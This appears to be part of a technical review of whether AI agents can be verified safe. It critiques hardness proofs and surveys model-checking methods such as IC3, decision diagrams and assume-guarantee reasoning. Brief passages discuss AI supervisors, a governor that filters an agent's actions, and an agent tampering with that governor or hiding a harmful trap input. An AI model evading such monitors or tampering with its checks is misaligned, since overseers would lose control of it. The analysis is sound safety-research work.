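Yao's main complexity result concerns a simpler setting than the planning theorems, in which a policy maps an input to an output and nothing unfolds over time. The proof is a reduction from tautology, the coNP-complete problem of deciding whether a logical formula is true for all truth values of its variables.

Yao turns a formula with n variables into a policy that reads n bits as truth values for those variables. The policy acts safely if the values make the formula true and unsafely if they make it false. For the formula "a, or b, or neither", the policy is safe on all four possible inputs. Without "or neither", it is unsafe only when a and b are both false. The policy is perfectly safe exactly when the formula is a tautology, so checking for perfect safety is coNP-hard. The problem is also in coNP, since one unsafe input disproves safety. The proof is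 correct, and it agrees with the earlier result for runs of limited length.

Yao then extends the result to policies that may occasionally fail. If the formula is not a tautology, at least one of the 2ⁿ inputs is unsafe, so the policy's error rate is at least 2⁻ⁿ. Checking that a policy meets a tolerance smaller than 2⁻ⁿ is therefore as hard as checking that it never fails. The proof does not cover larger tolerances.

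Yao nevertheless places the 10⁻⁹ tolerance that society might demand in aviation or medicine "squarely within this intractable region" for any sufficiently complex system. But for such systems, 10⁻⁹ is too large to fall in the region the proof covers. With n = 100 input bits, 2⁻ⁿ is about 8 × 10⁻³¹, and 10⁻⁹ is more than 10²¹ times larger. As systems become more complex, n grows and the region shrinks.

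The proof covers a tolerance of 10⁻⁹ only if the policy reads at most 29 bits. That allows at most 537 million inputs, which a computer checking a million a second can try in nine minutes. Yao points out that an agent making a thousand decisions a second with an error rate of 10⁻⁹ would fail about once every 12 days, so the tolerance may have to be stricter. At 10⁻¹⁵, the proof covers policies that read up to 49 bits, and a thousand such computers could try every input in about a week. In general, when the proof applies to a tolerance ε, there are fewer than 1/ε inputs to try.

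Verification can be hard even when the tolerance for error is larger. To decide whether an error rate is above or below a threshold of exactly 10⁻⁹, a verifier has to count unsafe inputs, and Littman and colleagues' PP-completeness theorem covers problems of this kind. If either answer is acceptable when the rate is close to the threshold, the verifier can estimate the rate from samples instead.

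An error rate is also an average over inputs, and Yao argues that a capable optimiser would seek out the rare unsafe ones. If so, the agent must be safe on every input, and the coNP-hardness result applies in full.

Yao's second hardness argument uses a pseudorandom function, which has a secret key and whose outputs look like coin flips to anyone without the key. Yao describes a policy that causes a catastrophe whenever the first bit of the function's output is 1, and concludes that checking it takes exponential effort. But about half of all inputs lead to catastrophe under this policy, so a tester who tries twenty at random has only about a one-in-a-million chance of finding none that do. The argument works better if the policy does harm on a single secret input, which random testing would almost never find. Such a trap is a real obstacle to checking programs from someone who wants to hide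 one.

### Are safe policies vanishingly rare?

Yao also claims that the set of safe policies has measure zero, meaning that it takes up no volume in the space of policies, just as a line takes up no area on a sheet of paper. If so, a policy picked at random would have zero probability of being safe.

The proof concerns a common type of neural network. Each setting of the network's weights is a point in a space with many dimensions. Yao defines a network's safety margin as its distance from the boundary of unsafe behaviour and calls the network safe if the margin is at least ε. A small change to the weights can always reduce the margin, and Yao infers that every safe network has unsafe ones arbitrarily close to it.

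This is wrong for any network that exceeds the safety requirement by some margin. Suppose a robot must stop whenever a person comes within one metre. A robot set to stop at 1.5 metres stays safe if the setting changes by a few centimetres. Among the safe settings, only the one-metre setting has unsafe settings arbitrarily close to it. The margin varies continuously with the weights, as Yao says, so a network that exceeds the requirement is surrounded by a region of nonzero volume in which every network is safe.

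Yao's own experiment supports the same conclusion. Of 50,000 random linear policies, 186 (0.372%) were safe, meaning their probability of harm was below the threshold of 0.01. If the set of safe policies had measure zero, the sample would almost certainly have contained none. Someone who could recognise a safe policy would have to draw about 270 policies on average to find one.

Yao extends the claim from perfect safety to looser tolerances by treating the policies that meet a loose tolerance as a subset of those that meet a strict one. This is backwards, because every policy that fails less than once in a billion times also fails less than once in a hundred.

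A separate argument is based on counting functions. There are 2 to the power of 2ⁿ ways to assign a yes or no to every n-bit input. If only one of these functions is safe, then for n = 10 the safe fraction is about 1 in 10³⁰⁸. The same calculation applies to any task with one right answer for each input. For example, the function that tests whether a ten-bit number is prime is just as rare, but programmers can easily write it because they don't choose functions at random.

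### The trilemma

Gumbau Mezquita's central theorem is that no verifier can be sound and complete and also run in polynomial time. The proof covers a single finite environment and then all finite environments together.

For a single environment, Gumbau Mezquita's argument uses descriptive complexity, which classifies problems by the logic needed to state them. On finite structures whose elements are ordered, least fixed-point logic can express exactly the problems in P, and the stronger partial fixed-point logic can express exactly those in PSPACE. Gumbau Mezquita asserts that specifications for a self-improving agent need the stronger logic, but does not prove it. A plain "never" requirement needs only least fixed-point logic if the states are listed explicitly. The conclusion still holds for succinctly described worlds, where even a plain "never" requirement is PSPACE-hard to check.

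Gumbau Mezquita also states that if P differs from PSPACE, some specifications have no sub-exponential verification procedure. This doesn't follow, because P ≠ PSPACE rules out only polynomial-time procedures, and many growth rates lie between polynomial and exponential, such as n raised to the power log₂ n. For n = 100, this is about 2 × 10¹³ steps, or about five hours at a billion steps a second, while 2¹⁰⁰ steps would take about 40 trillion years. Ruling out such intermediate procedures would require a stronger assumption.

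For all finite environments together, Gumbau Mezquita relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can decide, for every first-order sentence, whether it is true in all finite structures. The proof represents the run of a Turing machine as a finite grid, with a row for each time step and a column for each square of tape. A sentence can require that the grid begin correctly, follow the machine's rules and end with the machine halting. Some finite grid satisfies this sentence exactly when the machine halts, so its negation is true in all finite structures exactly when the machine never halts.

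The demand for a guarantee that covers every finite environment is a weaker objection to verification than it seems. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that safety is decidable in any one finite environment. It is therefore also decidable across all environments up to a given size, because there are finitely many of them, although checking them all may take far too long. Trakhtenbrot's theorem also does not rule out proving a particular claim about environments of every size. If the warehouse robot locks each gate and checks that the aisle is empty before going in, the same short argument proves it safe in a warehouse with any number of aisles. Programmers likewise prove that a sorting program works on lists of every length.

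The trilemma restates the earlier point that a verifier can have only two of soundness, completeness and speed. It holds unless P equals PSPACE, even though some of the reasoning around it fails. The practical harm of incompleteness depends on how many useful agents the verifier would wrongly reject, which the proof does not show. Gumbau Mezquita nonetheless treats incompleteness itself as a failure of verification.

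### Agents that rewrite themselves, and their supervisors

Gumbau Mezquita demands such a broad guarantee because a self-improving agent may turn into something its designers did not foresee. Suppose an update rule turns each program into its successor, depends only on what the program does, and makes at least one safe program unsafe. Gumbau Mezquita proves that no algorithm can decide for every program whether the update preserves its status as safe or unsafe. Rice's theorem applies because whether the status is preserved also depends only on what the program does.

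The proof counts a program that never answers as unsafe, which is odd because such a program does no harm. But the proof doesn't need this assumption, since Rice's theorem requires only that some programs count as safe and others don't.

A more serious problem is that the theorem does not support Gumbau Mezquita's inference that no algorithm can tell whether a program's successor will be safe, even when the current program is known to be safe. An update rule that replaces every program with the same unsafe program meets all the theorem's conditions. Under this rule, whether a program's safety status changes is undecidable only because no algorithm can decide in general whether the original was safe. If the original is known to be safe, then its status is known to change, because the successor is always unsafe.

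For some other update rules, the prediction is undecidable. Suppose safety depends only on a program's response to input A, and the update replaces that response with the program's response to input B. Knowing that the response to A is safe does not help determine whether the response to B is safe.

Each of these update rules sometimes turns a safe program into an unsafe one. An agent can avoid this by installing a successor only after checking a proof that the successor is safe, provided the checker is sound. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the theorem may not apply if an agent can choose only from a small, fixed set of permitted changes, but notes that the agent would then lose capacity for self-improvement.

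Another proposal is to have one AI supervise another. Gumbau Mezquita argues that a supervisor able to audit a general agent must be a general agent itself, and so is just as hard to certify. Adding another supervisor above it only moves the problem up a level. Yampolskiy described a similar regress in 2016. A proof is only as reliable as its checker, that checker needs checking too, and the last checker is usually a fallible human. He concluded that certainty is impossible, but that probabilistic methods should give people as much assurance as they are willing to commit resources to. The proof-checking regress applies equally to a proof about a pocket calculator, so it gives no reason to expect verification to get worse as agents improve.

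Gumbau Mezquita's version does depend on capability, because it assumes that a supervisor must be as capable as the agent it supervises. A weaker supervisor, on this argument, observes the agent's behaviour on only finitely many inputs, so the agent could behave well on those and badly on others. That is a good argument against relying on tests alone, but a verifier that reads the agent's program can reach conclusions about untested inputs. The simple verifier from the warehouse example certifies the careful policy in every state without running it. Such a verifier also does not need to modify itself, although Gumbau Mezquita's proof assumes that every supervisor does.

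### Limits from information and communication

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, argues that verification has limits even with unlimited computing power. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, while a million random digits almost certainly have high complexity. Hasan encodes an interaction (an input, the system's output and the policy it should obey) as a string x.

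The theorem is that a fixed, sound proof system cannot prove, for any x and any large enough n, that x complies with the policy and has complexity above n. If it could, a short program could search through all proofs, find the first of this form and print its x. That program's length grows only with the number of digits in n, so for large n the complexity of x would be below n, contradicting the proof. The argument adapts a 1974 theorem by Gregory Chaitin.

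Hasan then claims that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant interaction above a given complexity. This does not follow, because a verifier can prove that an interaction complies without proving anything about its complexity. Suppose a policy requires a car to stay below 30 kilometres an hour, and an interaction contains a detailed camera image and a speed of 20. The image may be enormously complex, but the verifier only has to read the speed. Hasan recommends attaching a proof to each interaction instead, but if the claim were true, some compliant interactions would have no proof to attach.

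Agreeing on what an agent should do also takes communication. In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) studies human and artificial agents that exchange messages about one or more objectives. The agents start from different beliefs and must, with high probability, come to expect nearly the same value for each objective. For two agents and one objective, Nayebi proves that a number of messages proportional to D + 1/(ε²δ²) is enough, where D is the number of states, ε is the permitted disagreement and δ is the permitted chance of failure. In a world with forty yes-or-no variables, D is about a trillion. If the agents start from the same beliefs, an earlier theorem by Scott Aaronson gives a bound that does not depend on D.

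*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) also proves a lower bound on the overhead of reaching agreement, which no amount of computing power or rationality can avoid once there are enough objectives or agents. Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is intractable, and recommends that people agree on a smaller set of objectives or rank them by priority. Because finite samples miss rare but very harmful states, Nayebi also recommends concentrating oversight on the situations that matter most for safety. These results concern how people and machines settle on a requirement, not how hard it is to check an agent against one already written down.

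Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that any specification of an ambiguous concept such as "harm" must be incomplete. Young proposes enforcing limits physically instead, so that they hold regardless of the software's state.

### Proofs about particular designs

These arguments establish only that no verification procedure is sound and complete for every possible agent, and that even for agents in finite worlds, no sound and complete procedure is also fast unless P equals PSPACE. Jilk says this does not rule out proving that one particular agent follows its rules. Jilk sees the difficulty as the amount of work, since developers would need a new proof after every revision, and a proof about a learning agent would have to cover everything it might experience.

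Jilk also describes an option that would require less verification, in which a separate program examines each action the agent proposes and passes it on only if the rules permit it. Developers would need to verify only this "deontological governor", which stays the same as the agent learns. Jilk expects the governor to be fairly straightforward to build and verify if an algorithm can decide whether an action is permitted. But the rules must also stop the agent from tampering with the governor, and people ultimately care about the consequences of actions. Predicting consequences requires a model of the physical world and the people in it, and the available models are incomplete.

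Yampolskiy accepts that developers could in theory design a particular AI with the safety properties they want, but doubts that they will. Yampolskiy's 2020 estimate is based on a leading machine-learning conference, where perhaps 100 of more than 10,000 attendees went to a workshop on safety. If safety researchers make up 1% of the field and are ten times as productive as their colleagues, they have about a 9% chance of building the first general AI. Yampolskiy concludes that there is about a 91% chance of having to deal with an arbitrary AI.

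Conference attendance is a crude basis for such a forecast, and the argument also shifts the meaning of "arbitrary". In Rice's theorem, the word means that one procedure must work for every program. An AI whose developers gave no thought to safety is still one particular program, and the theorem does not rule out proving something about it. Such a proof might be very hard to find, though, because nobody designed the system to make one possible.

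## The view that structure defeats the worst case: symbolic methods

Researchers in formal verification dispute the view that proofs must fall behind. They argue that the number of states is a poor guide to how hard a system is to verify. The condition "the gate is locked" describes half the states of the forty-variable warehouse, about 550 billion of them, in four words. A symbolic method works with such descriptions instead of visiting the states one by one. Burch, Clarke and colleagues (1992) argued in *Symbolic Model Checking* that systems with many components often have a regular structure, which a verifier can exploit with symbolic methods but not by listing states.

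### A long run with a short proof

Suppose the binary counter with 64 switches, which can run for centuries, also has a lock that starts off and that no action changes. In the forbidden state, the lock and all the switches are on. The system is safe because the lock never turns on, and a verifier can confirm this by reading the 64 actions once. With a thousand switches, the run would be far longer, but the same proof would work.

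"The lock is off" is an inductive invariant, meaning it holds at the start, every step preserves it, and it rules out all bad states. Checking an invariant like this means considering a single step from any state that satisfies it, so the length of the run doesn't matter.

A safety requirement can be true without being inductive. In the small warehouse, the careful policy never lets the robot and a worker meet. The requirement also holds in the state where the robot is alone in the aisle with the gate open, but a worker may walk in one step later. The careful policy never reaches that state, but a check of single steps cannot rule it out. The requirement becomes inductive if we add that the gate is locked whenever the robot is in the aisle. Finding such additions is the difficult part, and people often call it the "Eureka!" step, as Feldman, Immerman and colleagues note in *Complexity and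 Information in Invariant Inference* (2019).

### Decision diagrams

The method that Burch and colleagues used computes the exact set of reachable states but stores it as a binary decision diagram (BDD), which works like a flow chart. For example, the set might contain every state where a and b are both on, or c and d are both on. The diagram tests a and, if a is on, tests b. If both are on, the state is in the set. Otherwise the diagram tests c and then, if necessary, d. Four tests describe a set of seven states. The diagram saves space by merging the paths that lead to c, so it needs only one copy of the tests for c and d.

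The order in which a diagram tests variables can greatly affect its size. With 20 such pairs of variables, a diagram that tests the two members of each pair consecutively has 40 nodes. One that tests the first member of every pair before any of the second members has about 2.1 million, because it has to record which of the 20 first members were on.

A second diagram describes the transitions, using one copy of the variables for the state before a step and another for the state after. The verifier starts with the set of initial states. In each round, it applies a few operations to the diagrams to add every state the system can reach in one more step. Randal Bryant showed in 1986 that each set has exactly one diagram for a given order of variables, so the verifier can detect immediately when the set has stopped growing. It then checks whether the set contains a forbidden state.

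Burch and colleagues tested this on simple processor pipelines, which read two numbers from registers, combine them and write back the result. The 12-bit version had about 1.5 × 10²⁹ reachable states. The diagram representing the transitions of an 8-bit version had 42,000 nodes, and verifying that version took about 22 minutes on a workstation of the time. The diagram grew only in proportion to the number of bits, because the researchers had grouped the variables by bit position and only a carry bit and a few control signals pass from one position to the next.

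If the processor could also multiply, much more information would pass between positions, and the diagram would quickly become unmanageable. Changing the order would not help, because Bryant proved in 1991 that the diagrams for multiplication are exponentially large in every order. Burch and colleagues say that their method does not improve the worst-case complexity of model checking.

Small diagrams are not always enough either. In the system with the lock, every intermediate set has a small diagram, but each round adds only one state, so 64 switches need about 2⁶⁴ rounds. Burch and colleagues describe a shortcut that reduces this to about 64 rounds by combining one-step transitions into two-step transitions, then four-step ones, and so on. It works well for the counter, but they warn that the diagrams for many steps at once are often impractically large.

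### Bounded model checking

Another approach is to turn the question into a logical formula and give it to a SAT solver, a program that can often solve problems like 3-SAT quickly in practice.

Bounded model checking tests whether an accident can happen within a fixed number of steps. It makes one copy of the system's variables for each moment in the run, then builds a formula that requires the first copy to be an initial state, each later copy to follow from the one before, and at least one copy to be a forbidden state. For a hundred steps in the forty-variable warehouse, this takes 101 × 40 = 4,040 variables, plus some for the robot's actions and the chance events. If the solver finds values that make the formula true, those values describe an accident step by step. If it shows there are none, no accident can happen within a hundred steps, and the engineer can try a larger number of steps.

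The search stops when it finds an accident or when time or memory runs out. By itself, it doesn't prove that a system is safe forever, but it is still useful for finding mistakes. *Introducing Certificates to the Hardware Model Checking Competition* (Froleyks, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes relying on deep but incomplete searches of this kind as common industrial practice.

K-induction turns bounded checks into full proofs. Gurfinkel and Ivrii, in *K-Induction without Unrolling*, call it the first successful technique for unbounded model checking with SAT solvers. The solver checks that the requirement holds for the first k steps, and that k good states in a row can never lead to a bad one. In the small warehouse, k = 2 is enough. The careful policy can lead to an accident from only one good state, in which the robot is alone in the aisle and the gate is open. No step leads to that state,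 because the policy locks an open gate at once and never unlocks it. But k-induction is impractical for the system with the lock. If the lock were on, the switches could count through 2⁶⁴ − 1 good states before reaching the bad one, so k would have to be 2⁶⁴.

### IC3

*SAT-Based Model Checking without Unrolling* (Bradley, 2011) introduced the algorithm IC3, also known as property-directed reachability (PDR). IC3 builds an inductive invariant from many small pieces, and each SAT query concerns a single step.

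IC3 keeps a list of conditions F₀, F₁, …, Fₖ. F₀ describes the initial states. Every state that the system can reach within i steps satisfies Fᵢ, although other states may satisfy it too. Each condition after F₀ begins as the safety requirement itself, and IC3 gradually strengthens it. After checking that no accident can happen within one step, it repeats the following procedure:

1. Ask the solver for a state that satisfies Fₖ and is one step from a forbidden state.
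2. If there is one, look for states that could lead to it, and deal with those first. If this chain goes all the way back to an initial state, it is a possible accident, and IC3 stops.
3. Otherwise, drop as many details of the dangerous state as possible, provided that the system still cannot reach any state matching the remaining details in the relevant number of steps. Exclude all the matching states at once.
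4. When no dangerous state is left, add Fₖ₊₁ and copy forward every exclusion that still holds one step later. If two neighbouring conditions are now the same, that condition is an inductive invariant, and IC3 stops.

In the system with the lock, the first dangerous state has the lock on and every switch on except the rightmost. IC3 can drop the details about the switches, which leaves "the lock is on", so it adds "the lock is off" to F₁. This still holds one step later, so IC3 copies it to F₂. F₁ and F₂ are now the same, so the proof is finished after a few dozen easy questions.

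IC3 could also have dropped the lock first, which might have left it with "the leftmost switch is on". The system can't reach such a state in one step, but it does eventually. IC3 would have added "the leftmost switch is off" to F₁, failed to copy it to F₂, and had to look for something else. It keeps a separate condition for each number of steps so that a bad guess like this wastes time but does not make the proof wrong.

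IC3 always stops because its conditions can describe only finitely many sets of states. With n variables, though, the bound on the number of rounds is 2ⁿ + 1. Bradley reports that a typical run on a nontrivial problem involves tens of thousands of easy queries and produces hundreds or thousands of intermediate lemmas, and compares this to the way a person builds up a proof.

### When the invariant is hard to find or very long

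IC3's ability to generalise can greatly reduce the work of proving a system safe. In an example from Feldman and colleagues, an n-bit number starts at zero, every step adds an even number to it, and the forbidden value is the odd number whose bits are all 1. The system is safe because the number stays even. The example obscures this by using n further variables to determine which bit is the lowest, so the invariant needs n clauses. With n = 40, an algorithm that excludes dangerous states one at a time has to exclude about 22 trillion, while a simple version of IC3 needs about 1,600 questions.

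Even when a short invariant exists, finding it can be hard. Feldman and colleagues prove that deciding whether a system has an invariant of polynomial length is complete for Σ₂ᴾ, the class of problems that can be solved by guessing a short answer and then solving a coNP problem to check it. Checking a proposed invariant is in coNP because a single step that breaks it refutes it. Σ₂ᴾ lies between NP and PSPACE, so the search for short invariants is probably easier in the worst case than a PSPACE-complete problem, but it is still at least as hard as any problem in NP.

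They also prove a limit that doesn't depend on any unproven assumption. It applies to algorithms, such as IC3 and its variants, that get information about a system only through queries of the form "If this condition holds now, must that one hold after one step?" In the worst case, such an algorithm needs exponentially many queries to find a short invariant, even with unlimited computation between them. So no improvement in how IC3 generalises will make it fast on every system that has a short invariant. The theorem does not cover methods that read the system's description directly, and a verifier normally has that description.

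An invariant can also be short in one form and very long in another. Suppose a system has 40 switches, all off at first, and every action flips two of them. The system must never reach the state where only the first switch is on. It is safe because the number of switches that are on is always even, and this is the only inductive invariant that proves it safe. IC3 writes its invariants as lists of clauses, and this one needs 2³⁹ clauses, or about 550 billion, because each clause can exclude only one state with an odd count. A decision diagram needs 79 nodes, since it only has to track whether the count so far is odd or even. IC3 can also prove the system safe if someone gives it an extra signal that computes whether the count is odd or even. Most theorists expect that some safe systems have no short invariant in any form.

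### What the tools can do

At the *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025* (Preiner, Froleyks and Biere, 2025), the winning tool, rIC3, solved 274 of 330 safety problems about circuits, proving 175 circuits safe and finding failures in the other 99. Each tool had an hour per problem on a 16-core machine. Of the 594 safety and liveness problems in this format, 86 were not solved by any tool. The organisers had removed problems that all the tools could solve within ten seconds, so these figures understate how often the tools succeed on the whole collection.

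The problems at the 2024 competition included processor cores and programs translated into circuits. A tool that declared a circuit safe had to supply a certificate based on an inductive invariant, which a separate program checked. Froleyks and colleagues found that more than 80% of these certificates were less than twice the size of the circuit. One exception was a certificate with more than 7 million gates for a counter with fewer than 2,000, although checking it still took less time than finding it.

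The certificates also exposed mistakes in the tools, which can have bugs even when the algorithms they implement are sound. When the organisers tried the tools on randomly generated circuits before the competition, every tool produced invalid certificates at first. After the developers had fixed many of the bugs, 44 of the 1,536 certificates and failure traces in the competition were still wrong.

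A separate contest uses Petri nets, models in which transitions move tokens between places. *Model Checking Contest, Results for 2026* (Kordon, Dal Zilio and colleagues, 2026) reports on 147 models in 1,953 versions. The largest new model, a supply chain, has 130,004 places and 80,003 transitions. Even if each place could hold at most one token, the number of conceivable states would have about 39,000 digits. The tools together computed 79% of the requested answers, with at most an hour for each run. That figure covers models of all sizes, including some with only a handful of places.

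These results are good evidence that verification can be possible even when a system has a huge number of states. But most of them come from systems that people designed piece by piece, and a trained agent may not have the same kind of structure.

### Adding probabilities

Decision diagrams can also store numbers. Each path then ends in a value, such as the probability of success from that state, instead of "yes" or "no". SPUDD, a planner that Jesse Hoey and colleagues published in 1999, runs value iteration on such diagrams. The probabilistic model checkers PRISM and Storm can use them to compute the chance that an MDP reaches a forbidden state.

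Suppose 37 of the 40 variables in the large warehouse describe lights and labels that affect neither the robot nor the workers. A table of success probabilities would have about a trillion entries, but the diagram needs at most seven tests, all on the other three variables. The saving disappears when many states have different values. If the 40 variables are worth 1, 2, 4, 8 points and so on when they are on, every state has a different total, and the diagram needs about a trillion endpoints. A planner can merge nearly equal values, but its answer is then approximate.

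For some MDPs, a verifier can avoid calculating the value of each state. Chatterjee and colleagues look for a simple formula h that gives an upper limit on the total expected reward from each state. The main condition is that, for every action in every state where the run continues, h must be at least the expected reward from the next step plus the expected value of h after it. Like an inductive invariant, this condition covers only single steps, but together with some technical conditions it ensures that no policy's total expected reward over the whole run exceeds h, up to a constant.

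One of their examples is a gambler with x tokens who chooses between two bets, which win with probability 0.4 and 0.3. A win earns one point and one token, and a loss costs a token. The gambler plays until the tokens run out. Suppose that h(x) = λx for some number λ. For the better bet, the condition is

λx ≥ 0.4 × (1 + λ(x + 1)) + 0.6 × λ(x − 1),

which simplifies to λ ≥ 2. The other bet requires only λ ≥ 0.75. The gambler can therefore expect to earn at most 2x points, however cleverly they choose their bets. This covers infinitely many states, because x has no upper limit. A similar calculation shows that the gambler can also earn at least 2x, so the bound is exact.

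Linear programming finds the best formula of this type in time polynomial in the length of the MDP's description. Chatterjee and colleagues' program took less than half a second on this example and less than a second on each of four others. In one of those, a robot often moves left when commanded to move in another direction, and the reward is the number of steps it takes before leaving its permitted area.

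This is consistent with the theorem that succinct MDPs are EXPTIME-hard, because the method covers only MDPs that a single loop with linear arithmetic can describe, and it finds the best linear bound, which may be far from the true value. For example, if each step halves x and earns one point until x falls below 1, the total reward grows with the logarithm of x. The total is 20 points for x = 1,000,000, but the error of a linear bound can grow without limit as x increases.

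## The view that structure defeats the worst case: compositional reasoning and abstraction

Symbolic methods look for a compact description of the whole system's states. Verifiers can also avoid building the whole system. Compositional reasoning proves facts about the parts and combines them, while abstraction replaces the system with a smaller, conservative model. Ten components with ten states each can have ten billion joint states, but if each component can be checked alone, the verifier has only a hundred states to examine.

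### Promises between components

Suppose the warehouse aisle has a lamp at its entrance. A gate controller runs the lamp and the gate's lock and senses where the robot and the workers are. It turns the lamp green only when the gate is locked and no worker is inside the aisle. To unlock the gate, it turns the lamp off, waits one step, and then unlocks only if the robot is at the dock. A separate program handles the robot's routes, crates and battery charge, and lets the robot enter the aisle only when the lamp is green.

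Let G be the requirement that the robot and a worker are never in the aisle together, and let A be the statement that the robot never enters unless the lamp is green. Assume-guarantee reasoning proves G with two separate checks:

- The robot satisfies A, however the lamp behaves.
- The gate controller and the workers satisfy G alongside any robot that satisfies A.

If both checks succeed, the whole warehouse satisfies G, because the check of the gate controller covers a set of robots that includes the real one.

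Suppose the robot's program has 10,000 states and the gate controller and workers together have 1,000. Checking the whole warehouse could mean examining 10 million combinations. Checking the robot alone involves its 10,000 states and the two settings of the lamp, or 20,000 combinations. Checking the gate controller adds 2,000 more, because a stand-in replaces the robot and is either at the dock or in the aisle, moving in any way that A allows. If a developer later rewrites the route planner, they have to repeat only the robot's check. This partly answers Jilk's worry that every revision would need a new proof.

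Cliff Jones and Amir Pnueli developed assume-guarantee reasoning in the early 1980s, and *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (2026) describes it as a central tool of model checking.

### When each promise depends on the other

In the lamp example, the robot's promise holds whatever the gate controller does. Often, though, two components rely on each other, and the reasoning can become circular. *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning Methods* (2010), by Kedar Namjoshi and Richard Trefler, warns that rules for such circular reasoning can be delicate.

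Two robots drive in convoy, both starting at 1 metre per second. At each step, each robot adopts the speed that the other had one step earlier. Each is therefore guaranteed to stay below 2 metres per second as long as the other has done so at every earlier step. Both robots start below the limit, and if both have stayed below it up to some step, they will at the next one too, so neither ever reaches 2 metres per second. This argument is sound because each guarantee depends only on earlier steps. If each robot instead matched the other's speed within the same step, the guarantees would not keep them below the limit, because both could travel at 10 metres per second and still follow the rule.

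Liveness requirements cause problems even with a delay. Suppose two robots meet at a doorway, and each will go through once the other has. It is true of each robot that it eventually goes through if the other does, but both may wait forever.

### The cost of a complicated assumption

The assumption about the lamp is easy to track because it concerns one step at a time. *On the complexity of modular model checking* (Vardi, 1995) studied assumptions in linear temporal logic, which describes single runs, combined with guarantees in a branching logic, which can also describe the different ways a run might continue. Checking time grows linearly with the size of the component and the guarantee, but doubly exponentially with the length of the assumption. The problem is EXPSPACE-complete, so this growth is largely unavoidable in the worst case.

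*An automata-theoretic approach to modular model checking* (2000), by Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi, shows that the problem remains EXPSPACE-hard even for one fixed guarantee. It is only PSPACE-complete if the assumption A and the guarantee G are both in ∀CTL, a simpler branching logic whose statements must hold for every possible continuation. If both are in linear temporal logic, a verifier can use ordinary model checking on the formula "if A, then G", as *Parametric Linear Dynamic Logic (full version)* (2015) notes.

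These results shift the difficulty from the number of joint states to the assumption. This helps if one short sentence can state everything that a component relies on in its surroundings.

### Finding the assumptions

Someone has to think of the assumption in assume-guarantee reasoning, as with an inductive invariant. Henzinger, Qadeer and Rajamani (1998), in *You assume, we guarantee*, tried the method on large problems and found that success "depends critically" on constructing suitable abstract versions of the components.

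*Learning to divide and conquer* (Păsăreanu, Giannakopoulou and colleagues, 2008) automated the search for assumptions with an algorithm that learns finite automata from examples. In the warehouse, the algorithm would propose an assumption about the robot and check the gate controller under it. If an accident is still possible, the assumption permits too much, and the algorithm tightens it. Otherwise, it checks whether the real robot satisfies the assumption. If the robot doesn't, the verifier tests whether the behaviour that violates the assumption leads to an accident. If it does, the design has a fault; otherwise, the assumption was too strict, and the algorithm relaxes it.

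Automation made it possible to test how much decomposition helps, and it helped little. *Breaking up is hard to do* (2008), by Jamieson Cobleigh, George Avrunin and Lori Clarke, tried every way of splitting each system in a set into two parts, using two different verifiers, and increased the number of repeated tasks to see how large a system each approach could handle. Assume-guarantee reasoning could verify larger systems than checking the whole at once in only a few cases, and those systems were only a few sizes larger. The study covers two-part splits with learned assumptions, so an engineer who understands the design might do better. But it is fairly strong evidence that splitting a system in two does not usually help by itself.

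Compositional reasoning works better when the parts interact little. *STV+AGR* (2022), a tool for multi-agent systems, builds the assumptions for one module from the modules close to it. *Towards Assume-Guarantee Verification of Strategic Ability* (2023) reports noticeable improvements on large models of asynchronous agents with independent goals.

### Promises about probabilities

Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2013), in *Compositional Probabilistic Verification through Multi-Objective Model Checking*, extended the method to components that involve both chance and choice. Mertens, Quatmann and Katoen (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty*, illustrate their rule with a sender, a channel and a receiver. The sender has a collision with probability below 0.1. If collisions are that rare, the channel broadcasts the message with probability at least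 0.8. If the broadcast is that reliable, the receiver gets the message with probability at least 0.7. The rule lets a verifier conclude, without building the combined model, that the complete system delivers the message with probability at least 0.7.

Each link in this chain involves two probabilities at once. To check the channel, a verifier looks for a strategy that keeps the probability of a collision below 0.1 but broadcasts with probability below 0.8. If no such strategy exists, the channel meets its guarantee.

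Mertens and colleagues also study systems whose probabilities are not known exactly. For example, a worker might walk into an open aisle with a probability somewhere between 0.1 and 0.3. The rules still work if that probability can change at every step in response to what has happened so far, but they do not carry over directly if it is fixed at an unknown value, as a worker's habits might be. A verifier can still treat the fixed probability as if it could change, which is sound but may make the system look more dangerous than it is.

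In another version of the method, assumptions are themselves small probabilistic models. This version is complete, meaning that every true specification can be proved using some assumption. But that assumption may have to be as large as the component it describes, in which case the method saves no work.

### Tasks that follow one another

Components can also be arranged in sequence, like the rooms of a building or the stages of a job, so that an agent leaves one by an exit that leads into the next. Nobody can then identify the most dangerous policy within a component without knowing what lies beyond its exits.

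Watanabe, van der Vegt and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Value Iteration with Pareto Caching*, illustrate the problem with two policies for leaving a room. The first leaves by the left door with probability 0.2 and by the right with probability 0.7. The second leaves by the left with probability 0.6 and by the right with probability 0.2. If the probability of an accident is 0.8 beyond the left door and 0.3 beyond the right, the first policy leads to an accident with probability 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.37, and the second with probability 0.54. If the accident probabilities beyond the doors are instead 0.2 and 0.7, the totals are 0.53 and 0.26, so the second policy is safer.

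A verifier can deal with this by keeping every policy that might be the worst for some combination of dangers beyond the doors. The results of these policies form a Pareto curve. The verifier analyses each type of room once and reuses its curve wherever that type occurs.

Watanabe, Eberhart and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Probabilistic Model Checking with String Diagrams of MDPs*, tested a prototype that calculates expected rewards. On models of 50 batches of 100 data packets, the prototype took 1 to 3 seconds, while the model checker PRISM took 56 to 65 seconds. On a patrol through the rooms, floors and buildings of a neighbourhood, with about 100 million positions, the prototype took 22 seconds, while PRISM did not finish in 20 minutes. In similar patrols, hiding half of the repetition from the prototype roughly doubled its running time, so reusing results for repeated parts accounts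 for much of the gain.

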